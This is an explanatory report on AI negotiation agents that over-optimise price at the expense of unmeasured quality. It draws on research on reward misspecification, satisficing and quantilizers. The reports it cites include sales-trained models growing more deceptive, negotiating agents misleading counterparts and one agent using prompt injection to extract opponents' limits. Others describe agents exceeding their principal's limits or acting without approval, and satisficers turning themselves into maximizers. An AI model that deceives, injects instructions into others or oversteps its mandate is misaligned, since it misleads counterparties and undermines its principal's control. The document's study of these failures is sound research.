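Suppose the delegate in the maintenance deal has the same mixture of motives, with a weight of L·r on measured surplus and 1 − L on the clinic's true surplus. Below $70, another dollar off the price adds L·r to its score and subtracts 0.5·(1 − L), because the clinic loses 50 cents on balance. With the full reward, the delegate stops at $70 if L is less than a third, and otherwise goes down to $50. Halving the reward raises that limit to a half, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to five sixths. The clinic loses nothing by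 muting the reward here, because above $70 the delegate's concern for the clinic also gives it a reason to seek a lower price.

This only works if the delegate knows that care suffers below $70 and roughly how much the clinic loses as a result, which the clinic itself doesn't know. A delegate that cared only about the clinic's interests but assumed the supplier would do the job properly at any price would still bargain down to $50.

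### How far to trust the model

Wang and Huang call their axioms undeniable, but the second is open to question. They argue that a single overall score counts as one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But one dimension would be enough if the clinic could score its delegate on true surplus, since that score would lead the delegate to $70. The clinic's difficulty is that the supplier's care cannot affect any score the clinic computes when it signs.

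They also infer from the fifth axiom that the damage grows as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 quality dimensions and twenty create at least 210. Evaluators are unlikely to add measures that quickly, so the measured share shrinks. But the main result doesn't show that a smaller measured share means a larger loss. In the square-root example with L at 0.5, the loss is 5% when one of two equally valuable dimensions is measured. It is only about 0.5% when one of a hundred is measured, because a single rewarded dimension can't draw much effort away from the other 99.

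Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort spent on measured dimensions can also benefit unmeasured ones, which reduces the distortion. In the same way, the workshop visit teaches the manager about both cost and care.

The largest uncertainty is how much residual concern, if any, trained models have. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain where people get theirs. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that law and custom fill the gaps in a contract, and she would expect blame, a bill or a bad conscience if she broke the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligned AI will need some way to consult such outside norms.

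Language models have at least learned from text full of such norms, and some do act on more than their stated payoff. In another version of Malenfant's game, the agent's partners were scripted, so it was possible to calculate exactly when helping would lower the agent's own payoff but raise the team's total. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, though both understood the payoffs perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when the payoff was just below the break-even point. In Wang and Huang's model, Fable 5 behaved as if L were low, and Sol as if it were close to 1.

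Even a single model's concern may depend on the situation. When Fable 5 played the full game without scripted partners, it uncovered the hazard in 56% of cases when doing so was free, but in only 6% when the fee was 0.15, even though both agents would still have gained if both had paid. The models were also told that a hazard existed, whereas a clinic's delegate may have to think of careless maintenance unprompted. Malenfant also didn't test models after training on price alone, and such training could well weaken any concern they started with.

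Wang and Huang propose estimating L by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation. To do that for maintenance, the clinic would have to measure care in at least some of its contracts, and it could then use those measurements to score the delegate.

### An agent with no residual concern

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a more general version of the case in the bottom row of the table, where L is 1. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of these attributes, and the AI has no other connection to what the person wants.

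Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, so the AI wouldn't have settled there. The theorem covers every continuous goal that always increases with the attributes it includes, so halving such a goal or giving it diminishing returns makes no difference.

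The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem shows that if two conditions hold, the AI eventually leaves the person below any given level of utility, however low. The first is a mathematical property called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if, for instance, the value of each attribute relative to the resources it uses falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

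Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of them in the system's goal. Whichever two the designer picks, the system eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. When the goal consists of revenue and engagement quality, the outcome improves for a while first, so stopping the system early would have left the designer better off. Limiting optimization can therefore help even when the AI gives no weight to what the goal leaves out.

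The first theorem describes the clinic's deal quite well. A delegate that optimised price completely would push the price down to $40 and care down to the lowest level the deal allows. But the other theorem's second condition fails, because the supplier walks away below $40, and the clinic still has a true surplus of 15 at that price. The result would be much more worrying if neglect under the contract could injure a patient.

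They consider two remedies, an AI that leaves the omitted attributes untouched and a person who revises the goal at regular intervals. They prove that if an AI doesn't waste resources, giving it a goal containing the attributes the person currently cares about most leads to improvement, as long as the AI stays close to its starting point. The person can then let it move a short distance, look at the result and set a new goal. In the clinic's case, every dollar from $100 down to $70 is an improvement of this kind. But software agents may finish negotiating in minutes, and the clinic won't find out about the maintenance until months later, when it can revise the goal only for the next contract.

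## Does pushing harder on a measured term damage the unmeasured ones?

In the maintenance example, each dollar the delegate takes off the price below $70 costs the clinic $1.50 in neglected machines. That figure is hypothetical, and the case for muting depends on it, because muting helps the clinic only if the loss is more than a dollar. If the loss were only 20 cents, each dollar off the price would leave the clinic 80 cents better off, and it should want the hardest bargainer it could find.

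Direct evidence would come from an experiment that varied how hard an AI buyer pushed on price and then measured the work the supplier delivered. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this question separately, such as how a model's honesty changes when training rewards sales, and how people work after a buyer has paid them little.

### Honesty in models trained to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a short biography, then chose between two pitches.

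El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever of two pitches most customers chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. Neither method rewarded honesty. After training, the models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o judged whether each one involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. When people checked 20 of these judgments, they agreed with 18.

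The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs.

| Model and training method | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
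| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 6.3% is the margin above an even split in the first row. In that run, deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between GPT-4o's repeated gradings of the same pitches. The 14.0% comes from the second row and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches were deceptive more often after training, but its sales did not rise noticeably.

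The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches increased in all eight sales runs, by between 6% and 57%. The improvement in selling also carried over to real people, who preferred the version of Llama trained with text feedback to the untrained one in 520 of 925 choices.

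One pitch by a trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer comparing two pitches can't check such a claim.

Every prompt, before and after training, told the model to stay "true to the provided description", but deception still increased. El and Zou didn't run the experiment without that instruction, so their results don't show how much deception it prevented. The clinic should not assume that a line about good faith in the mandate would undo the effects of price training.

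A sales pitch only loosely resembles a negotiation. The model writes one message, with no reply and no bargaining over price. It also misleads the same person whose choice earns it the reward, whereas a buying delegate that lies would mislead the supplier and might never harm the clinic. But in both cases the reward depends on how a reader reacts to claims the reader can't verify. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on price, for instance, falsely told sellers that it could "go no higher". The sales experiment is therefore some evidence that pressure on a measured goal can erode an AI's good faith. It isn't evidence about the supplier's care, which depends on how the supplier reacts to the deal.

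### How the other side feels about a hard bargainer

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair or the terms of a lease or a job. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning how firmly the agent should advance its own interests. A prompt could score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

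Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, an agent with a warmth score of 100 earned about 259 points more than an equally dominant agent with a warmth score of 0. An agent that scored 0 on both warmth and dominance earned about 1,200. Among completed deals, however, the warm agent earned about 61 points fewer, and a fully dominant agent earned about 41 more than a fully submissive one. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents deadlocked more often, but their appendix tables show no clear effect of dominance on the chance of a deal.

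After each negotiation, the AI counterparts rated how satisfied they were. Warm agents got higher ratings, almost entirely because they reached a deal more often. In completed negotiations over price alone, ratings were around 5.7, and going from no dominance to full dominance lowered them by only about 0.01. On this evidence, an AI that bargains hard and still closes the deal leaves its AI counterpart about as satisfied as a gentle one does.

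That is mildly reassuring for a clinic worried about a resentful supplier. But the negotiations ended at the agreement, so no counterpart had a chance to do worse work afterwards. The people who service the clinic's machines may also react differently from the software that negotiated the contract. In a validation study, simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with human ones, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings.

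The competition is also an imperfect test of pressure. Contestants chose their own prompts, so warm and cold agents could differ in other ways. One agent that scored zero for both warmth and dominance had the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible", and a few entries like that would make warmth look more useful than it is. Warmth and dominance scores together explained less than 1% of the variation in any outcome.

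The results of two of the best agents suggest that satisfaction depends partly on how an agent wins. One planted instructions in its messages (prompt injection) to make counterparts reveal their limits. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. The agent with the most points in the lease and job negotiations reasoned carefully about both sides' priorities before making offers, and it had the second-highest satisfaction rating in the competition. Those negotiations covered several issues, so an agent could gain on one by conceding another. A delegate that bargains only over the price of a maintenance contract has much less room to do that.

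Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. A supplier that badly needs work might therefore sign at $50 with even the rudest delegate. The risk of deadlock would then do little to restrain the delegate, and the supplier would be left with a thin margin.

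### How people work after a low price

A low price can lead to poor work in two ways. The supplier may cut its costs to protect its margin, as in the maintenance example, or the people doing the work may feel cheated and stop making any effort they can't be forced to make.

In *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) studied the second reason by testing how sellers respond to generous prices in a gift-exchange experiment. Buyers offered prices, and a seller who accepted one then chose the quality of the good. Low quality was the most profitable choice for the seller, so buyers who expected sellers to be purely self-interested would have offered as little as possible. Instead, buyers offered well above the market-clearing price in the hope of good quality, and on average they got it. In *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998), the same three economists concluded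 that such reciprocity may be able to keep prices permanently above the competitive level.

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) examined what happens when a price disappoints the seller. Students in Zurich traded a product worth 140 points to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. In four cases out of five, normal quality cost the seller 20 points and low quality cost 25, so a seller who chose low quality gave up 5 points to reduce the product's value to the buyer by 40. Trading was anonymous and the groups changed every round, so neither side had a reputation to protect.

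The buyer first picked a type of contract, and two sellers competed for it in an auction. The auction fixed the price in a rigid contract but only a minimum in a flexible one, where the buyer chose the price later, up to a limit of 140. Fehr and colleagues also ran one version with a limit of 95 and another that replaced the auction with a random draw from earlier auction prices. The table gives the results when the seller's costs were low.

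| How the parties arrived at the price | Average price | Sellers choosing normal quality |
|---|---|---|
| An auction fixed it | 41 | 94% |
| A random draw fixed it | 41 | 84% |
| The buyer chose it later, up to 95 | 47 | 81% |
| The buyer chose it later, up to 140 | 51 | 75% |

The sellers who received the highest average price did the worst work. The experiment tested Oliver Hart and John Moore's theory that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A seller who has competed for a rigid contract at 41 expects 41, but under a flexible contract the same seller may hope for 80 and resent getting 45. When buyers with flexible contracts chose prices near the minimum, fewer than 60% of sellers delivered normal quality. Those buyers had to pay at least 75 to get the same quality as under rigid contracts.

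Even so, buyers didn't profit from paying more. Buyers with flexible contracts earned the most, 83 to 84 points on average, at prices between 35 and 54. Fehr and colleagues estimate that each extra point of price raised the share of normal quality by about 0.9 percentage points. Normal quality was worth 40 points more to the buyer than low quality, so that improvement was worth only 0.36 points. In the clinic's terms, a dollar off the price caused 36 cents of damage, compared with $1.50 in the maintenance example. Paying more would have been worthwhile only if low quality had cost the buyer over 111 points. A skipped inspection that closes the clinic for a day could do that much harm relative to the price, but many lapses would not.

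Sellers also varied widely around the average. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 27 never chose low quality, and another 24 chose it only under flexible contracts. A delegate would have trouble telling in advance which kind of supplier it was dealing with.

If the same psychology applies to maintenance, how the parties arrive at $50 matters as well as the price itself. A supplier that won an open tender at $50 might accept it as the market price, while one that expected $85 and lost a long argument might not. Asking the supplier to promise good care might not solve this. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder report in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* that the central mechanism persists when the parties can make informal agreements and renegotiate.

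The estimate of 36 cents could be too low for the clinic, because the sellers in Zurich saved nothing by doing poor work. A supplier that gets $50 and needs at least $40 has a reason to send junior technicians, however politely the delegate bargained. The estimate could also be too high, since a real supplier may do good work to get the contract renewed. If the supplier has its own AI negotiator, the technicians may never learn how the price was reached and so may have less to resent, but they would still have to work within the budget.

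### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varies how hard an AI buyer pushes on price and then measures what its counterparty delivers. The price experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues also end once a deal is reached.

Researchers could test this directly with freelance proofreaders. An AI buyer would negotiate a fee with each freelancer for correcting a text that contained planted errors, and the freelancer would receive that fee whatever the quality of the work. The researchers would count the errors each freelancer missed but leave that count out of the buyer's score, much as Hong and colleagues used secret inspections to trace factory defects.

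The researchers would randomly assign the buyer's instructions, which would range from accepting any reasonable fee to getting the lowest one possible. They should also compare buyers with different amounts of training to negotiate on price, because instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference to prices in Anthropic's marketplace. Some freelancers should receive the same low fees as a fixed offer, without haggling. If these freelancers did better work than those who had haggled, the bargaining itself would be causing some of the damage.

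Comparing only completed deals would be misleading. A hard bargainer might drive away the most careful freelancers, who have other clients, and get worse work even if low fees made no one less careful. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving every freelancer a paid trial text before the negotiation. If the deals are independent, they would also need about 330 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in careful work from 75% to 65%.

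The researchers would then have to put a dollar value on each missed error, which would probably be the most disputable step. With that value, they could calculate how much quality the buyer lost for each dollar it saved at different fees. The fee at which the buyer first lost more than a dollar of quality per dollar saved would correspond to the $70 in the clinic's example.

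## What does it mean to give the agent a price target instead of the lowest price?

If the clinic found out that care starts to suffer below $70, it could give its delegate that figure instead of telling it to get the lowest price. A delegate that accepts an offer because it meets a threshold, without looking for the best one, is satisficing. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people decide this way because they rarely have the time or knowledge to compare every option. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), a paper on designing biological sequences, applies Simon's idea to computing. With limited resources, a program usually improves its current solution step by step and settles for one that is "good enough".

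### When it pays to stop early

Search theory, a branch of economics, shows when stopping at a threshold is the best policy. Suppose the clinic collects quotes one at a time from many suppliers. Each quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $100, and getting it costs the clinic c dollars in staff time. If the best quote so far is p, the chance that the next one is lower is (p − 40)/60, and a lower quote saves (p − 40)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more quote is therefore

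(p − 40)² / 120.

The clinic should stop once this is no more than c, which means taking the first quote at or below 40 + √(120c). If a quote costs $7.50, the threshold is exactly $70, and the clinic needs two quotes on average. (Economists call this threshold a reservation price too, but it is different from the $100 that the clinic would pay at most.)

This reasoning gives an AI delegate little reason to stop at $70, because software can request quotes very cheaply. At 30 cents a quote the threshold falls to $46, and at 7.5 cents it falls to $43. Search theory also counts any price below the threshold as a gain, so a clinic that follows it would take $50. In the maintenance deal, the reason to stop at $70 is that a lower price harms the clinic, even if finding it costs nothing.

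### Three instructions with the same number

The clinic can put $70 into the mandate as a limit ("never pay more than $70"), as a stopping point ("once the supplier offers $70 or less, stop asking for a lower price") or as an approval threshold ("you may accept $70 or less without checking with us"). These instructions lead to different deals. Apart from following the instruction it is given, the delegate in the table tries to get the lowest price. With the stopping point or the approval threshold, the clinic would still pay up to $100. The figures in brackets are the clinic's true surplus.

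| Instruction | Supplier opens high but gives way to $50 | Supplier opens at $60 and would give way to $50 | Supplier won't go below $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $70 | $50 (20) | $50 (20) | No deal (0) |
| Stopping point at $70 | $70 (30) | $60 (25) | $80 (20) |
| Approval threshold of $70 | $50 (20) | $50 (20) | $80, if the clinic approves (20) |

A $70 limit doesn't protect the supplier's care, because it allows every lower price. It also makes the delegate walk away from the supplier that wants $80, although the clinic would gain $20 from that deal. The maximum amount in AP2's payment mandates is this kind of limit. A limit may strengthen the clinic's bargaining position, and a stopping point gives up discounts the supplier would have granted. But only the stopping point keeps the delegate from pushing the price down to $50.

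The stopping point applies only to the supplier's offers. If the delegate opens at $45 and the supplier agrees at once, the deal closes at $45 and the stopping point never applies. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on price opened at $10 with a budget of $56, so low openings are a realistic worry. The clinic could forbid offers below $70, but haggling usually ends somewhere between the two opening offers, so a delegate that opens at $70 will often pay more than that. At a final price of $80, the clinic is no better off than at $50.

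An approval threshold determines whether the agent can accept an offer itself or must ask first, but it doesn't determine how hard the agent bargains. In a sample prompt from Liu that combines a threshold with a limit, an agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a man called Ethan. The agent may settle for $2,650 or less without asking, must ask about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never agree to more than $3,600. The prompt also says that lower is better, so an agent offered $2,600 may accept it but still has a reason to keep bargaining.

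A model might stop at an approval threshold without being told to. The AI buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested often took the first price below their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest one. But a clinic that wants its delegate to stop at $70 should put that in its written instructions.

### What to do once the price is good enough

An agent that only has to meet a price target ranks all the deals that meet it equally. If the target is "$70 or less", the agent has no basis for choosing between a $70 contract with regular inspections, a $70 contract without them, and a $50 contract for careless work. The clinic therefore has to tell it how to choose.

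One way to use a price target is to trade the higher price for more careful maintenance. A supplier that would have accepted $50 gains $20 at $70, and the delegate can ask for something in return, such as a written inspection schedule, named senior technicians or a service log. None of these guarantees good maintenance, but the clinic can check whether a visit took place much more easily than whether a technician was careful.

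However, these extras reduce the supplier's margin. A promised visit that costs the supplier $5 leaves it with the same margin as a $65 contract without the visit. If a thin margin leads the supplier to cut corners, the clinic would lose $7.50 through neglect elsewhere, by the example's figures. The visit is worth requesting only if the clinic values it at more than $7.50, so the delegate should look for commitments that cost the supplier little, or pay slightly more than $70 for expensive ones.

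*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this approach by giving an agent an "aspiration set", which contains every outcome the user finds acceptable. In the paper's example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The clinic's aspiration set might contain every contract that costs between $70 and $75 and includes at least four inspections a year. The agent doesn't try to maximize anything in the set, which leaves it some freedom in choosing actions. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety, for example by preferring actions that have few side effects or that people would normally take.

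Their agent plans with a model of how its environment responds to each action. In simplified form, it repeats four steps:

1. It works out which results it can still reach after each possible action.
2. It chooses one candidate action freely, using criteria such as safety, and other candidates that would pull the result back towards the aspiration set if necessary.
3. It picks one of the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result inside the set.
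4. It updates its aspiration to fit the new situation.

If the aspiration is achievable at the start and the agent's model of the environment is right, this procedure guarantees that the expected result falls inside the set.

The clinic needs its delegate to hit the target price consistently, not just on average. A delegate that pays $50 half the time and $90 half the time pays $70 on average. But the clinic's true surplus is 20 in one case and 10 in the other, so it averages 15, half of what the clinic gets from a steady $70. Dima and colleagues mention low variance as one criterion an agent could use to choose among acceptable actions, but the clinic would have to require it.

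### Can a satisficer still use extreme means?

A price target limits how low a price the delegate seeks, but not the methods it uses to get there. While the supplier is still asking $85, a delegate with a $70 target has much the same reasons to bluff or threaten as one told to get the lowest price. If the clinic sets the target too low, say at $45, the delegate may never reach it and so may never stop pushing for a lower price.

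Current models seem to mislead the other side readily. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five, rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest). Agents that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The paper also found that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. A target of $70 at least removes the agent's reason to mislead the supplier once the price reaches $70.

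Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raises a more radical objection about satisficers that only need their expected result to reach a certain level. If such an agent can modify itself, it can often reach that level by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer's expected result is at least as good as a satisficer's. This may even be the simplest plan when the task is complicated and self-modification is easy.

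This example is adapted from one about a game show that a reader posted under Armstrong's article. Suppose the clinic's delegate wants an expected measured surplus of at least $30. There is an even chance that the supplier won't go below $80, leaving a surplus of $20. Otherwise, the supplier will offer $70 and, if the delegate refuses, $60. A satisficer can predict that it would accept $70, for a surplus of $30, so its expected surplus is (20 + 30)/2, or $25, which is too low. A maximizer would wait for $60, for a surplus of $40, so its expected surplus is (20 + 40)/2, or $30. The delegate can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximizer or committing to act like one.

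This argument applies to an agent that plans ahead to reach an expected value, but much less to one that follows a simple rule about offers, such as "accept the first offer of $70 or less". A rule-following agent isn't trying to raise its expected surplus, so it gains nothing by changing how it decides.

Other readers worried that a satisficer might build a maximizer instead of becoming one. An AI negotiator could do this by passing the haggling to a specialist agent told to get the lowest price. The resulting $50 contract would satisfy a target of "$70 or less".

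A target with a lower end as well as an upper end would remove this temptation. If only prices from $70 to $75 count as a success, a helper that gets the price down to $50 makes the delegate fail. One reader similarly argued that an agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips would not want to become a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer whose utility is capped. He also wrote that it could misbehave by obsessively counting the paperclips it has already made. A delegate that maximized its chance of a price between $70 and $75 might likewise keep asking the supplier for confirmation.

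Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, leads research on agents that avoid maximization altogether. Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, propose that designers express goals only as constraints and write the decision procedure by hand, so that training can't produce a tendency to maximize. Such an agent doesn't even maximize its chance of success. Dima and colleagues add that an agent whose target range starts with no upper limit can acquire one, because the range narrows from step to step. It therefore avoids maximization in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

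This answers the worry about self-modification well, but it only partly answers the worry about helpers. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their agent might cause others to maximize, and they leave it outside the project for now. Their design also needs a separate world model and decision procedure, which rules out using a single language model for everything. Versions that learn are at an early stage, with *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) reporting promising preliminary results on multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. A clinic that uses a language model can adopt the two-ended target and the advice about slack, but it doesn't get the guarantee.

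### Do language models keep to a target?

Without that guarantee, the clinic has to rely on the model to follow its instructions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could hold a quantity near a target. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to the quantity, which also drifted up and down at random. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Each model played ten times and could see the full history.

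Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often controlled both for a while, then let one grow far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. Near the end it was adding 325 units in a single step, which gained 325 points and lost nearly 110,000.

In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and they lost points for letting the totals drift apart. The totals started at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one goal from the eleventh step on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint that balance was necessary, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

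These results are a reason to test a delegate that must watch both price and care, but they don't show that a current one would fail. Both models date from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures without measuring how common they were. Many failures appeared only after tens of steps, whereas a negotiation may take ten messages or fewer. The risk could be greater for a delegate that negotiates hundreds of contracts in a row with its earlier decisions in view. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models start to copy their own past actions instead of responding to the situation, in which case one overly cheap contract could lead to another.

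Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tests whether models follow numerical instructions in actual negotiations. Its 1,764 scenarios combine each of 252 situations with each of seven tactics, such as false urgency or a very low opening offer. Each mandate has an approval threshold and a limit, as in Ethan's case. Liu ran 17 models with downloadable weights on 1,435 of the scenarios.

Depending on the model, between 1% and 26% of negotiations ended in an agreement beyond the principal's limit. Most models were near the bottom of that range, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was the worst. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, the agent made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval. When the principal changed the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterward satisfied only the old limit.

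These tests measure whether a model avoids prices that are bad for its principal, but not whether it stops pushing on price once the price is good, which is what the clinic needs.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these numbers more reliably than a prompt can. Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A program that checked binding steps before they took effect cut agreements beyond the limit from 4% of negotiations to none, and unauthorized steps from 12% to 2%. But neither this program nor a checklist of the agent's duties significantly raised the share of negotiations that ended in the right outcome without a serious breach of duty.

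AP2's payment mandates could do a similar job for the clinic, because they allow a minimum amount as well as a maximum. If the clinic set a minimum of $70 and a maximum of $75, the software would block a payment of $50 whatever the delegate had negotiated. The delegate would still need to know about the minimum, or it might negotiate a price it wasn't allowed to pay. The minimum would also exclude an efficient supplier that could do the work properly for $60.

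### What happens when the number leaks

An agent that knows the clinic's numbers can reveal them. In Liu's tests, the models told the counterparty their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and 16 of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that violated it. One model told an internet provider's billing agent that its client would complain to the regulator unless they agreed on a credit "at or above $145", and the provider paid exactly $145.

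Liu's scripted counterparty always exploits such a slip, so one revealing sentence reduced the careful rule-based delegate's share of the surplus from 0.70 to zero. Liu also added a similar sentence to the opening messages of two language models. Their share fell by about 0.3 in the cases where they reached a deal both with and without the added sentence and hadn't revealed the limit on their own.

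The damage depends on which number the delegate reveals. If it admitted to this counterparty that it could pay $100, it would pay $100 and leave the clinic with no surplus. If it presented $70 as its limit, it would pay $70, the best price for the clinic. This is a reason to tell the delegate only about the $70. The clinic could let it accept any price up to $70 and require it to ask about anything higher. The delegate then couldn't reveal the $100, and the clinic could still approve a deal with a supplier that wants $80.

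Current AI counterparties push much less hard than Liu's script. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, knowing the other side's limit was a disadvantage. Both sides named a price in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Buyers kept 58% to 70% of the available surplus, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers kept 62% to 68% when only the buyer did. When both sides knew, they split the surplus roughly evenly.

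Game theory predicts the opposite, because a seller that knows a buyer's maximum price can hold out for nearly that amount. The models' opening offers explain much of the difference. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit guessed, and in about two thirds of trials they opened with a price the other side couldn't accept. Agents that knew the limit opened more moderately and conceded more.

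If the clinic and its supplier split their $60 range as these agents did when only the seller knew both limits, the price would be between about $58 and $65. The supplier would agree to that price even though it knew the clinic could pay $100, and at that price the supplier starts to cut corners. So if the supplier uses a weak AI, the clinic is at more risk from its own delegate pushing on price than from the supplier learning its limit.

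But the clinic can't rely on that weakness. A supplier could exploit a leaked limit without a better model by adding a simple program, like Liu's script, that looks for the buyer's limit in each message, offers exactly that price and sticks to it.

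## How can the optimization itself be made milder?

A target of $70 would solve the clinic's problem if the clinic knew that care starts to suffer below that price. Without that knowledge, the clinic can keep lower prices as the delegate's goal but limit how strongly the delegate selects for them. Under this approach, called mild optimization, the delegate chooses options that score well but stays close to ordinary behaviour.

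### Choosing at random from the better deals

In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* explains precisely how it satisfices. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

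Suppose that purchasing managers at similar clinics sign maintenance contracts at $50, $60, $70, $80 and $90 equally often, and that the delegate can get any of these prices.

| Fraction (q) | Prices the delegate picks from | Measured surplus | Loss from reduced care | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 | $50, $60 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.6 | $50 to $70 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
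| 0.8 | $50 to $80 | 35 | 11.25 | 23.75 |
| 1 | $50 to $90 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The figures are averages. A middle value of q is best, because a smaller q gives the clinic too many careless contracts and a larger q gives it too many expensive ones.

Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. Let p(d) be the probability of deal d under the base distribution and c(d) its hidden loss, which can't be negative. The quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction q of the base distribution, so it picks any deal with a probability of at most p(d)/q. Its expected hidden loss is therefore at most

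sum of c(d)·p(d)/q = (1/q) × average hidden loss under the base distribution.

A delegate that picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary contracts does, on average, at most ten times the hidden damage of ordinary behaviour. In the clinic's case, ordinary contracts lose $9 on average, so a delegate that picks from the top 60% (q = 0.6) loses at most $15 on average.

This limit lets the clinic choose q without knowing where the damage starts. It can subtract 9/q from the average measured surplus to get the worst possible result for each setting: 5, 22.5, 25, 23.75 and 21, in the order of the table. The highest is at 0.6, which is also the setting that actually works best. The clinic does need the $9 figure, which it could estimate by checking the maintenance under a sample of past contracts. A rough estimate would do. If the clinic estimated the loss at $3, it would choose 0.4, and if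 it estimated $20, it would choose 0.8 or 1. In each case it would end up with more than the 20 it gets from the $50 contract.

No other rule gets a better average score than a quantilizer under the same limit. If a rule picked some deal with a probability above p(d)/q, all the hidden loss might lie in that deal, and the rule would then exceed the limit. The best a rule can do is give the highest-scoring deals a probability of exactly p(d)/q each, as a quantilizer does.

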